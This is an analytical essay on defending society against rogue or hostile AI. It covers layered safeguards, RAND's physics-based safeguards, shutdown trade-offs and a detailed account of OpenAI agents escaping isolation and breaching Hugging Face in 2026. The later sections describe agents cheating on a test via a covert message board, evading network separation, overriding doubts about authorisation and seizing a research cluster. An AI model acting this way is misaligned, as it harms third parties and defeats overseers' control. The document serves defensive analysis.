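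A common reply is that a misaligned AI would avoid such a gamble and wait until it was stronger. Barten and Martin give three reasons why it might not wait. It may expect its developers to delete it or shut it down, and so have little to lose. It may want something well short of world domination, or it may overestimate itself.

Ordinary resilience is most clearly useful against moderately capable AI. An AI that is good at hacking but poor at strategy may well attack the power grid in a way engineers have rehearsed for, and offline backups would work against it whether or not a foreign government had sent it. A successful attack might leave nobody able to learn from it, but a country whose institutions survived would have a stronger warning than any laboratory test could provide. It could then search for other copies of the AI, restrict similar models and spend more on defence.

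Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, calls such defences a stopgap. He thinks they would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level, so they would improve safety for months to years. He adds that this might be crucial in bridging the gap. If companies keep building stronger AI at the same speed during that time, the stopgap only postpones the danger.

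A moderately capable AI can still be hard to beat. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people, had more resources and coordinated against them. A million copies of a competent hacker are a greater threat than one, so whether an AI is still in the moderate range depends partly on how many computers it can run on. Resilience can affect that number. For example, a cloud company that keeps intruders off its machines limits how many copies can run.

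To stop an early rogue AI, Barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. If three layers each miss 20 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of attacks get past all three. In their invented example, an AI called LogiCore-7 that runs a logistics network has passed its alignment tests, but it secretly copies itself and breaks into the control systems of partner warehouses. Security software notices unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitor flags the AI's heavy use of computing power, and people isolate it before it can do much. The example explains how layers work, but it can't show that they would, because Barten and Martin chose an AI that leaves traces.

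Layers of defence help only if the attacker has to get through all of them. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if an AI can win in one field and that victory is enough for a takeover. For example, if an AI persuaded someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, excellent air filters and a secure power grid wouldn't help. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it is uncertain how many such fields there are. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present and cyber as moderately favouring it, though they call these ratings speculative.

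They also point out that defensive AI has to obey the law, while a rogue AI can steal money, take over other people's servers and pay people to work for it. But defenders can ask banks and police for help and speak openly to the public. This balance may well change as an AI becomes stronger, because a weak rogue AI needs human accomplices, who may report it, while one with its own robots and factories can act without them.

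### How long the moderate range lasts

Carlsmith calls the period in which AI could help most with defence the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". During this period, AI systems are capable enough to improve the world's security radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures therefore enlarge the sweet spot. An AI that could have seized power in a poorly defended world may be unable to do so in a better defended one, where people can use it to strengthen defences further.

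He isn't sure there will be a sweet spot. AI might become able to take over before it can help much with defence, or capabilities might advance so quickly that the sweet spot lasts almost no time. People might also fail to get the necessary work out of the AIs because they can't judge its quality. And AI might learn to speed up AI research well before it learns to do useful safety work.

Byrnes is one of those who expect the period to be very short. He thinks superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI built on principles similar to the human brain's, and that today's large language models will never get there. He guesses that once this new kind does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas "AI 2027" assumes millions. He expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years,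 and possibly in less than a week, so it would spend almost no time in the moderate range.

AI-assisted resilience would then face a dilemma. If news of the method got out, many groups would rush to use it and progress would speed up even more. If the developers kept it secret, nobody else could use the new AI to strengthen society. He thinks one group with a large lead could deliberately slow down, but realistically only by months.

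Byrnes argues that ordinary language models won't harden the world enough before the new kind of AI arrives, even though he estimates that it is probably five to 25 years away. His reason is what he calls free energy, meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken or closed off, such as badly secured chips and people who are open to manipulation. A more capable AI can find more of these opportunities. A superintelligence may find many flaws in a network where a moderately capable AI finds none, so five years of patching by weaker systems wouldn't eliminate them.

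This argument is strong for software and persuasion but weaker where the attacker needs to build things, since an AI that becomes superintelligent in a week would still need factories to make its robots. Byrnes thinks it holds even there, because he believes AIs could wipe out humans after very little preparation and rebuild the economy afterwards. He says that expecting such a sudden change is an unpopular view.

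The board game Go offers some precedent for AI passing rapidly through the human range. According to *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner, and an AI can't practise taking over a country in this way. One commenter on *The Problem* objects that its overall case depends on very fast progress.

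A short period could still contain a lot of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts very rapid technological development once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. If AI did ten years' research on air filters in one year, defenders would have much better filters, but people or robots would still have to install them.

Current systems appear to be in the moderate range. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. METR, which tests AI capabilities, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks.

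When Buterin replied to "AI 2027" in July 2025, he cited a doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of such tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated about four months, on a stricter measure that requires an 80% success rate. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month (about 160 hours) in 13 months at the four-month rate and in 23 months at the seven-month rate.

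An AI that could do a month's work alone might still lose to a well-organised government. There is no fixed number of hours beyond which defenders can no longer win, because that depends on their defences, how many copies of the AI are running and what those copies can reach. If Byrnes is right, the measurements also track the wrong kind of AI, and the dangerous kind would barely show up in them until it was almost too late.

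Some people would rather lengthen the period than guess how long it will last. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Carlsmith sees some reason to save a slowdown for the sweet spot, when capable AI could use the extra time to strengthen defences. But he warns that a company is hard to believe if it races towards danger while promising to slow down at the last moment. A delay until 2040 would leave time for every rollout in the table, if someone started them. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect a superintelligence to find a channel that isn't in the table.

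## The view that some safeguards can hold against any AI

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find a way round almost any defence that people build. But two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, want to base defences on tasks in which intelligence doesn't help. For example, if someone picks a ten-digit number at random and tells nobody, a superintelligence has the same chance as a child of guessing it first time, one in ten billion.

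Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, hypothesize that people can design reliable safeguards against a superintelligent AI. They don't claim a perfect defence is possible. They want AI researchers and security engineers to test the idea together. If they are right, these safeguards would work against a rival state's superintelligence as well as a rogue one, since both face the same limits.

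### Limits that apply to every AI

The hypothesis builds on earlier work by two other RAND researchers, Geist and Moon, who looked for things that even a superintelligent computer could not do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw on limits of computation, information and the physical world.

Some tasks need more computation than any machine could carry out. A common type of encryption key has 256 binary digits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. A computer that tried 10³⁰ keys every second would need about 2 × 10³⁹ years on average to find the right one. An AI might instead find a mathematical shortcut, and nobody has proved that everyday encryption has none.

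A one-time pad avoids this weakness by relying on a limit of information. Suppose that a water authority sends the digit 1 to open a reservoir gate and 0 to close it. Beforehand, the two ends share the result of a secret coin toss. If it was heads, the sender swaps the digits. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 can't tell whether it means "open" or "close", however clever it is. With a fresh toss for each digit, the same holds for a message of any length:

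P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

With a one-time pad, seeing the encrypted message does not change the probability that the original was any particular message, so a faster computer would not help an attacker decrypt it. This holds only if the pad is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. Whether a real organisation meets these conditions depends on its staff and the physical security of its buildings.

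The simplest physical limit is on what software can reach, since no command can turn a valve that has no motor. Physics also limits prediction, because small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. If an error the width of an atom grew tenfold with each bounce of a pinball, it would be a metre wide after ten bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that heat and quantum effects make some of this uncertainty impossible to remove, however intelligent the AI.

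Even with these limits, AI could far exceed human ability. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that can imitate ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but there would be nothing reassuring about it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis can still hold if AI is powerful in general, because it depends on whether defenders can make an attack require one of the few tasks that no AI can do.

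### From a limit to a working safeguard

Vermeer and Heitzenrater organise the work around four terms from security engineering. A primitive is a basic building block that rests on physics or mathematics. At the reservoir, it could be a random ten-digit code.

A protocol sets out how primitives work together. For example, the authority and the reservoir's operator could each keep a copy of the same printed sheet of codes, with separate codes for opening and closing the gate. The operator would obey an order only if it came with the next unused code for that order. An AI that intercepted a code for closing the gate could not use it to open the gate.

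To keep a protocol usable, staff might lock the sheet of codes in a safe, cross out each code after use and print new sheets well before the old ones run out, so that nobody is tempted to keep a copy on a phone.

The threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do. The utility might assume that the AI reads every message and controls every networked computer but cannot open the safe. If the utility later buys a maintenance robot that can open the safe, this assumption is no longer true, and the codes may be worthless even though the mathematics is sound.

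Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of Alice sending messages to Bob while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept them. They first assume that AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, and eventually that it can invent new physics. The defenders respond by moving the keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio signals and adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they switch to a one-time pad. With each layer, AIvan needs more time, computing power or energy, and someone is more likely to notice it. In the earlier model of a hidden plan, the layers increase both the number of months the plan takes and the chance of discovery each month.

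### Several approvers

An operator at the reservoir could read the codes to an AI that pretended to be her boss. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel, a route that bypasses the security protocol. They expect persuading a person to be less reliable for the AI than exploiting a software flaw, because the person may refuse or raise the alarm. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a dangerous order.

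Suppose a false order to open the gate has a 0.1 probability of deceiving each of the four approvers. If their errors are independent, the probability that it deceives all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

But the approvers may have more in common than this assumes. If all of them rely on the same county warning system, one false flood alert could deceive everyone at once. Suppose that this happens with probability 0.02. With n approvers, the total chance of failure is

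P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ

| Approvers | Chance of failure if errors are independent | Chance of failure with a shared source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

Adding more approvers after the third barely lowers the chance of failure, which stays at about 0.02. The utility would do better to give the approvers different sources of information. For example, one could drive to the reservoir and read the water level from a painted gauge. If this cut the shared risk to 0.002, three approvers would fail with a probability of about 0.003, compared with about 0.02 for ten people watching the same screen.

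The 0.1 chance of deceiving each approver is an invented figure, and it would be higher for a more persuasive AI. If the AI could deceive each person nine times out of ten, it would deceive four independent approvers 66 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk volunteers into letting him out, and he often succeeded, though not every time. A single human guard was therefore unreliable, but we can infer little from this about a chain of guards who have different information and instructions to report anyone who tries to persuade them.

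Reporting makes a large difference if the AI can try repeatedly. Let s be its chance of success on each attempt and r the chance that someone reports a failed attempt, which ends the attack. The AI eventually succeeds with probability

s / [s + (1 − s)r]

When s is 0.02, the AI succeeds about 4 per cent of the time if staff report half of all failed attempts, and about 67 per cent of the time if they report one in a hundred. A utility that punishes staff for false alarms may lose more security than it gained by adding approvers.

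Extra approvers can also cause dangerous delays. If the utility can reach each of them at night with probability 0.9, it can reach all four only 66 per cent of the time. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also suggest shared-secret schemes, which divide a secret among several people so that a set number of them can use it together. If any three of five people could approve an order, the utility could reach enough of them 99 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent and an AI had the original 0.1 chance of deceiving each person, it would deceive at least three about 0.9 per cent of the time.

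### What the hypothesis can answer

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of extinction risk from AI, sees a great advantage in this approach if it can be made to work. A world that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would be safe whether the AI was rogue or controlled by a hostile government. But the Observatory thinks RAND has not shown how to build such a world.

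The Observatory objects that humans have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND recommends. For example, the Stuxnet malware damaged nuclear equipment in Iran that wasn't connected to the internet. This only partly counts against the hypothesis, because Stuxnet didn't overcome a limit of physics. Someone probably carried the malware into the plant on a storage device. The failure was in what Vermeer and Heitzenrater call practices, which organisations can improve. A RAND paper on robots draws a similar distinction when it suggests that existing best practices could reduce the risks "if properly applied". But organisations often apply them badly, and an AI could look for one that does. The Observatory is therefore right to doubt that existing safeguards are enough, though stronger ones may still be possible.

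The Observatory's second criticism is that hardening the world would take too long. The hypothesis does not adequately address this, because Vermeer and Heitzenrater ask whether a safeguard would work once it was in place. Security checks could take years, and AI may improve much faster. Many systems would also need protection, including food, water, cars, power stations and weapons. Protecting most of them might not be enough against the AI the Observatory imagines, which kills one per cent of the world's population and frightens everyone else into submission.

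The last criticism is that an AI could invent something as unexpected as the atomic bomb was. The hypothesis withstands this criticism better for protecting secrets than for protecting cities. No discovery in physics could refute the proof that the one-time pad is secure, though a new kind of sensor might let an AI read the pad through the wall of a safe. Encryption cannot protect a city from a new weapon. Such a weapon would have to obey the laws of physics, but nobody knows how destructive a weapon those laws allow.

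### How hard extinction would be

RAND has also studied whether an AI could kill everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Vermeer writes that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They studied only whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would try.

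The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably kill more, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

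Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. An AI that had them produced on a huge scale without being stopped could make the whole planet uninhabitable. So the team could not rule out extinction, though it judged that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out.

An AI would need four things to succeed:

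- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The four requirements don't give defenders four separate chances, because they are no more independent than the approvers were. An AI that can secretly take over a country's chemical plants can probably also deceive people.

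Current AI systems appear to lack the abilities they would need to escape human control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), humanity could lose control only if AI became much better at making long plans without help, hiding its actions from the people who monitor it, getting access to physical systems and preventing anyone from switching it off. Of these, defenders can most directly influence access to physical systems, since people decide which machines to connect.

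Vermeer doesn't think the risk justifies halting AI, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends more research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on heat-trapping chemicals and better pandemic surveillance. The last three would also reduce the danger from human attackers.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the study gives too much weight to the difficulty of killing everyone. It replies that once people have lost control they will probably never regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to kill any survivors. Communities on remote islands might survive a pandemic, but not an AI that can come back for them a century later. This objection is hard to answer if the loss of control is permanent. It suggests that defenders should worry less about the number of survivors and more about whether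 they could take back control.

### Two forms of resilience

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives resilience two purposes. The first is to change systems in advance so that people could recover, at great cost, from a disaster that would otherwise be irreversible. The second is to make emergency shutdowns survivable.

Experts would assume that an AI had already escaped control and list the conditions that would still have to hold for people to regain control. Engineers would then build those conditions into the infrastructure. Besides the physical shutdown for power stations described earlier, Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorisation from a system that humans control. Their hardware would enforce this requirement, so changing the software could not remove it. If each authorisation lasted a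 week, a robot that an AI had taken over would stop within seven days.

The RAND paper on robots warns that a single software update may be enough to put hostile AI in control of millions of them. In a scenario from another RAND report, the AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones, so stopping the robots would not be enough. Gruetzemacher also wants regulators to monitor bioengineering equipment. He accepts that the full list would need large groups of experts and constant revision, and says it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

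The harm from a shutdown depends on its scale. Gruetzemacher sorts possible responses into three classes. The mildest affects no more than a single data centre. The next includes shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks and recalling robots. The most severe shuts down power and production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

He argues that the damage from an incident should be roughly as great as the damage from the response before authorities act. A simple calculation shows how preparation changes their decision. Let C be the harm that a shutdown would cause, L the harm from the AI that it could prevent and p the chance that it would prevent it. The shutdown is worth ordering when

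p > C / L

If C is 40 and L is 100, officials need to be more than 40 per cent confident that the shutdown would prevent the harm. If stores of food and medicine reduce C to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Officials could then act before the evidence was clear, but a government that acted at 10 per cent confidence would shut down essential services unnecessarily in up to nine cases out of ten.

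Preparation lowers C but does little to make a shutdown work. In a 2025 RAND paper on technical options for countering a rogue AI, Vermeer finds that network shutdowns would severely disrupt society and probably not be fully effective, because the internet spans the world and has many alternative routes. He doubts that existing tools could reliably stop an AI that had already spread globally. p may therefore be small even if a country has stockpiled enough supplies.

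For accidents in which no AI is resisting, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. They trip without an official's permission, so preparation doesn't affect whether they trip, but it still reduces the harm when they do. If someone tampers with a circuit breaker, the system should disconnect by default.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their findings. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of resilience, but the public cannot tell whether its plans would cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure.

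### What a programme aimed at a rival would supply

A resilience programme designed to withstand a rival state's AI would also do much to make emergency shutdowns survivable. A town without electricity needs the same generators, food and hand-operated pumps whether a foreign army or its own government cut the power. However, Gruetzemacher expects containing a widely distributed AI to require action in many countries at once. A war plan that relies on food from allies would fail if those allies had shut down their own ports and power stations to contain the AI.

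Such a programme would do less to keep recovery possible. It would probably encrypt communications and secure the power grid against intruders. But a government worried about foreign hackers mainly wants to stop outsiders from switching off its systems. To recover from a loss of control, its own people must be able to switch those systems off, even when the AI running them came from a trusted domestic company. Gruetzemacher therefore considers it unacceptable to design legislation with only human adversaries in mind.

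The two aims can conflict. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy includes making the country's AI ecosystem more resilient and countering its adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities. Such a strategy is more appealing if the threat of sabotage is weak. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

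If a company gives its data centres private power plants and backup sites abroad, they will be better able to survive a Chinese attack, but the American authorities will find it harder to contain a rogue AI running inside them. The government could ask for a manual cut-off at each site, though a saboteur who got in could use it too. Requiring four approvers would make sabotage harder but an emergency shutdown slower. One solution is to let any two people on duty turn the data centre off but require several more, with separate sources of information, to turn it back on. A saboteur could then cause an expensive interruption, but an AI would have to deceive more people before it could restart.

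## Infrastructure and cyber defence against states and against rogue AI

A manual cut-off at a data centre helps only if the people on duty know that something is wrong. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's computers spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, though nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. The breach is the best evidence so far of how defences designed mainly to stop human hackers cope with AI that attacks on its own.

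### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find a flaw in software and exploit it. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see how capable the models were, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

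*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

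The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the company's public models or published software.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left messages for one another | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
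| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal store of software packages that they had taken over | OpenAI took the store offline and closed the known route |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet through a different flaw | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it within days |
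| 16 July | Still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected its agents to the breach |

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. One team had seen an agent using a message board in May, but the people who led the response in early July did not know about the board or why it mattered.

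OpenAI's response on 5 July was good by ordinary standards. The company's technical report describes how staff removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the flaw they had exploited and told the software's maker about it the next day. But OpenAI had treated the problem as a flaw to fix, and the agents that had found it were still looking for others. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

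Most of the evidence about the failed defences comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Greenblatt says the agreement also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

### How the attackers differ

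In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

Volt Typhoon had to get in from outside, while OpenAI's agents started inside a trusted American company with a working login to one of its internal services. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the victim of a foreign attack, since outsiders attacked it with stolen logins and unknown flaws. The idea that a rival's AI and a rogue AI use the same channels therefore fits Hugging Face's experience much better than OpenAI's.

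The two attackers also face different restraints. A government has to consider retaliation, and its hackers usually need permission for a destructive attack. Some of OpenAI's agents considered whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but kept its goal of finding a solution. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

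A developer can strengthen this kind of restraint in advance. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. A country cannot install such restraints in a rival's AI, and a rogue AI may escape them by copying itself to a computer that lacks them.

A rogue AI also needs computing power, which a government already has. OpenAI's agents kept files and tools on other companies' services, but the models themselves ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI took more than a week to find everything that was running, even though it had full authority over its machines. If the models had copied themselves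 to rented computers in several countries, no single company could have shut them all down.

The agents were in a hurry, which made them easier to catch. They disabled the software store they depended on by overusing it, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during their attack. Volt Typhoon is known for using a network's own administrative tools so that its activity looks normal. A misaligned AI planning a takeover might be as patient as Volt Typhoon, so Hugging Face's success in catching a hasty attacker is little evidence of how it would do against a careful one.

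Identifying the attacker was also very different from an ordinary spy case. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found one of OpenAI's internal addresses during its investigation.

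No foreign intelligence agency would have helped its victim in this way. Investigators usually link a state's hackers to an attack by comparing it with earlier ones, but a new AI has no earlier attacks to compare. Once someone identifies the AI's developer, though, the evidence can be far better than in an espionage case. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.

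### Sorting the defences

These differences affect some defences much more than others. The table covers moderately capable attackers of both kinds, because a far superhuman AI might get past most of these measures whether or not a state controlled it.

| Measure | Against a rival state's AI | Against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws and writing secure code | Useful | Useful |
| Separating networks | Useful | Useful, unless the AI is already inside |
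| Operating equipment by hand | Useful | Useful |
| Tested recovery | Useful | Useful |
| Sanctions | Sometimes useful | Little use, since no government gave the order |
| Bans on foreign suppliers | Useful, because they close a way in | Little use against AI made at home |
| Perimeters that trust domestic systems | Useful against attacks from abroad | Little use, and possibly harmful |
| Monitoring of computing use | Little use, since a state has its own data centres | Useful if the AI has to rent or steal computers |
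| Monitoring inside AI developers' networks | Useful mainly against theft of models | Useful |

The July incident supports repairing software, but also shows how little one repair may achieve. On 19 July, agents took over a machine at OpenAI through a flaw that was already public, so updating the software promptly would have closed that route. However, the flaws that let them reach the internet and enter Hugging Face were new, and no updates existed to fix them.

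A large group of agents makes it more likely that someone finds a new flaw. Suppose that each agent has a probability q of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single agent finds the flaw, is one in a thousand, then 1,200 agents have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. Better code that halves q lowers that chance only to 45 per cent. Defenders would have to reduce q to about one in 11,000 to bring it below 10 per cent.

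The formula exaggerates the danger somewhat, because copies of the same model tend to try the same things. However, one discovery is enough if the agents share it. Greenblatt describes one agent that found a way to make a Hugging Face server release private files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the method. The same formula would apply to a government that ran 1,200 agents, and OpenAI expects attackers to use such groups deliberately.

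Separating networks is sound in principle, but organisations often leave gaps because people need to get work done. OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could use the store of software packages, which could fetch packages from outside. They used it to pass messages to each other and to get out of the isolated network. A water utility might leave a similar gap by keeping its pumps offline but letting a maintenance laptop connect to both the pumps and the internet. Such a gap would be as useful to a foreign government's AI as to a rogue one.

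Like Barten and Martin, OpenAI recommends several independent layers of defence. Its own defences fell short. Many agents shared one login to the software store, which also separated them from the internet.

Recovery worked better at Hugging Face. Before it knew what had attacked it, the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen logins. These steps would have been the same if the attacker had been a Chinese agency. The company also arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which was sensible because the attack had spread over a weekend.

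One intruder can use access that another left behind. At OpenAI, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier work. Similarly, if Volt Typhoon left a hidden way into a power company, a rogue AI might find and use it. A company that removes Chinese hackers from its network therefore also removes access that a rogue AI could use.

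#### Defences that suit one attacker

Sanctions can punish the officials behind an attack or deny them money and equipment. After the July breach, the United States had nobody abroad to sanction, and OpenAI did not want the attack to continue. If agents escaped from a Chinese company, the threat of sanctions might push Beijing to help contain them, but could also make officials less willing to admit that the agents were Chinese.

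Bans on foreign suppliers have a clearer purpose, since a rival government could order a company under its control to build in hidden access. But the breach shows how such a ban might also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

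A strict ban on Chinese AI would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool that worked in its response to an attack from an American laboratory. A ban might still be justified, because running the model in-house keeps the data private but doesn't rule out some harmful behaviour that its maker could have trained into it. Investigators would have less need for Chinese models if American developers gave approved investigators versions of their own models without the usual restrictions. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

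If a grid operator trusts domestic systems, or only blocks a list of Chinese hackers' internet addresses, its defences will fail against a rogue AI running on an American server or a competent government hacker who has rented one. Checking every connection, whatever its origin, would protect the operator from both, but would mean more work for its staff and suppliers.

Monitoring computing use helps when an AI has to find its own computers. A cloud company that checks who its customers are may notice a new account that rents thousands of chips and has no human owner. In July, such monitoring would probably have revealed nothing because OpenAI had approved the test and provided the computers, and the useful evidence was inside the company.

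OpenAI has since run the automatic review system it uses in its products on records of the incident, and found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. How much this would have helped depends on how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged, and on whether someone with the authority to act on the flags would have been willing to do so. OpenAI's staff had already investigated one real alert in June and decided not to stop the test.

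Such monitoring can also include reading the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI says it is expanding. An American utility can't monitor a foreign military's AI this way, and can only hope that developers at home monitor their own agents well. The public therefore relies on a defence that it doesn't run and can't see. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers would also have to make agents less inclined to break out, which hardening at Hugging Face could not do.

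### Repairing software before an attack

An AI that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) argues that ageing software, fast-improving AI and dependence on connected systems together create an acute risk. It proposes a series of meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, at which engineers from different industries would examine AI's ability to analyse code. They would review the findings of programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected defenders access to powerful AI for security work. They would also write practical guidance for infrastructure operators.

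Guidance on this timescale could change how a utility maintains its software, but it would not help during an attack that lasts a weekend. The agents needed three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, defenders need to repair flaws before many attackers have an AI that can find them.

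The July incident accidentally led to some code repair. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package store to JFrog, the company that develops it, and worked with JFrog to check the corrections. Everyone who installs them is now safer from any hackers. But within days of the first repair at OpenAI, agents found another flaw in the same product, which shows the limits of patching. This is a small example of Steven Byrnes's argument that when weaker systems patch code, they leave flaws for a stronger one to find. However, the defenders had spent only a few days closing the holes they knew about, and a long search with AI might have found the others first.

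After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a correction that doesn't break anything else and persuade every operator to install it. Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on. They may already have more reports than they can handle, and AI agents may also put pressure on them. A programme that reports 1,000 flaws to a team able to correct 50 a month has given it 20 months of work. If the list leaks during that time, attackers can exploit any flaw the team hasn't yet corrected.

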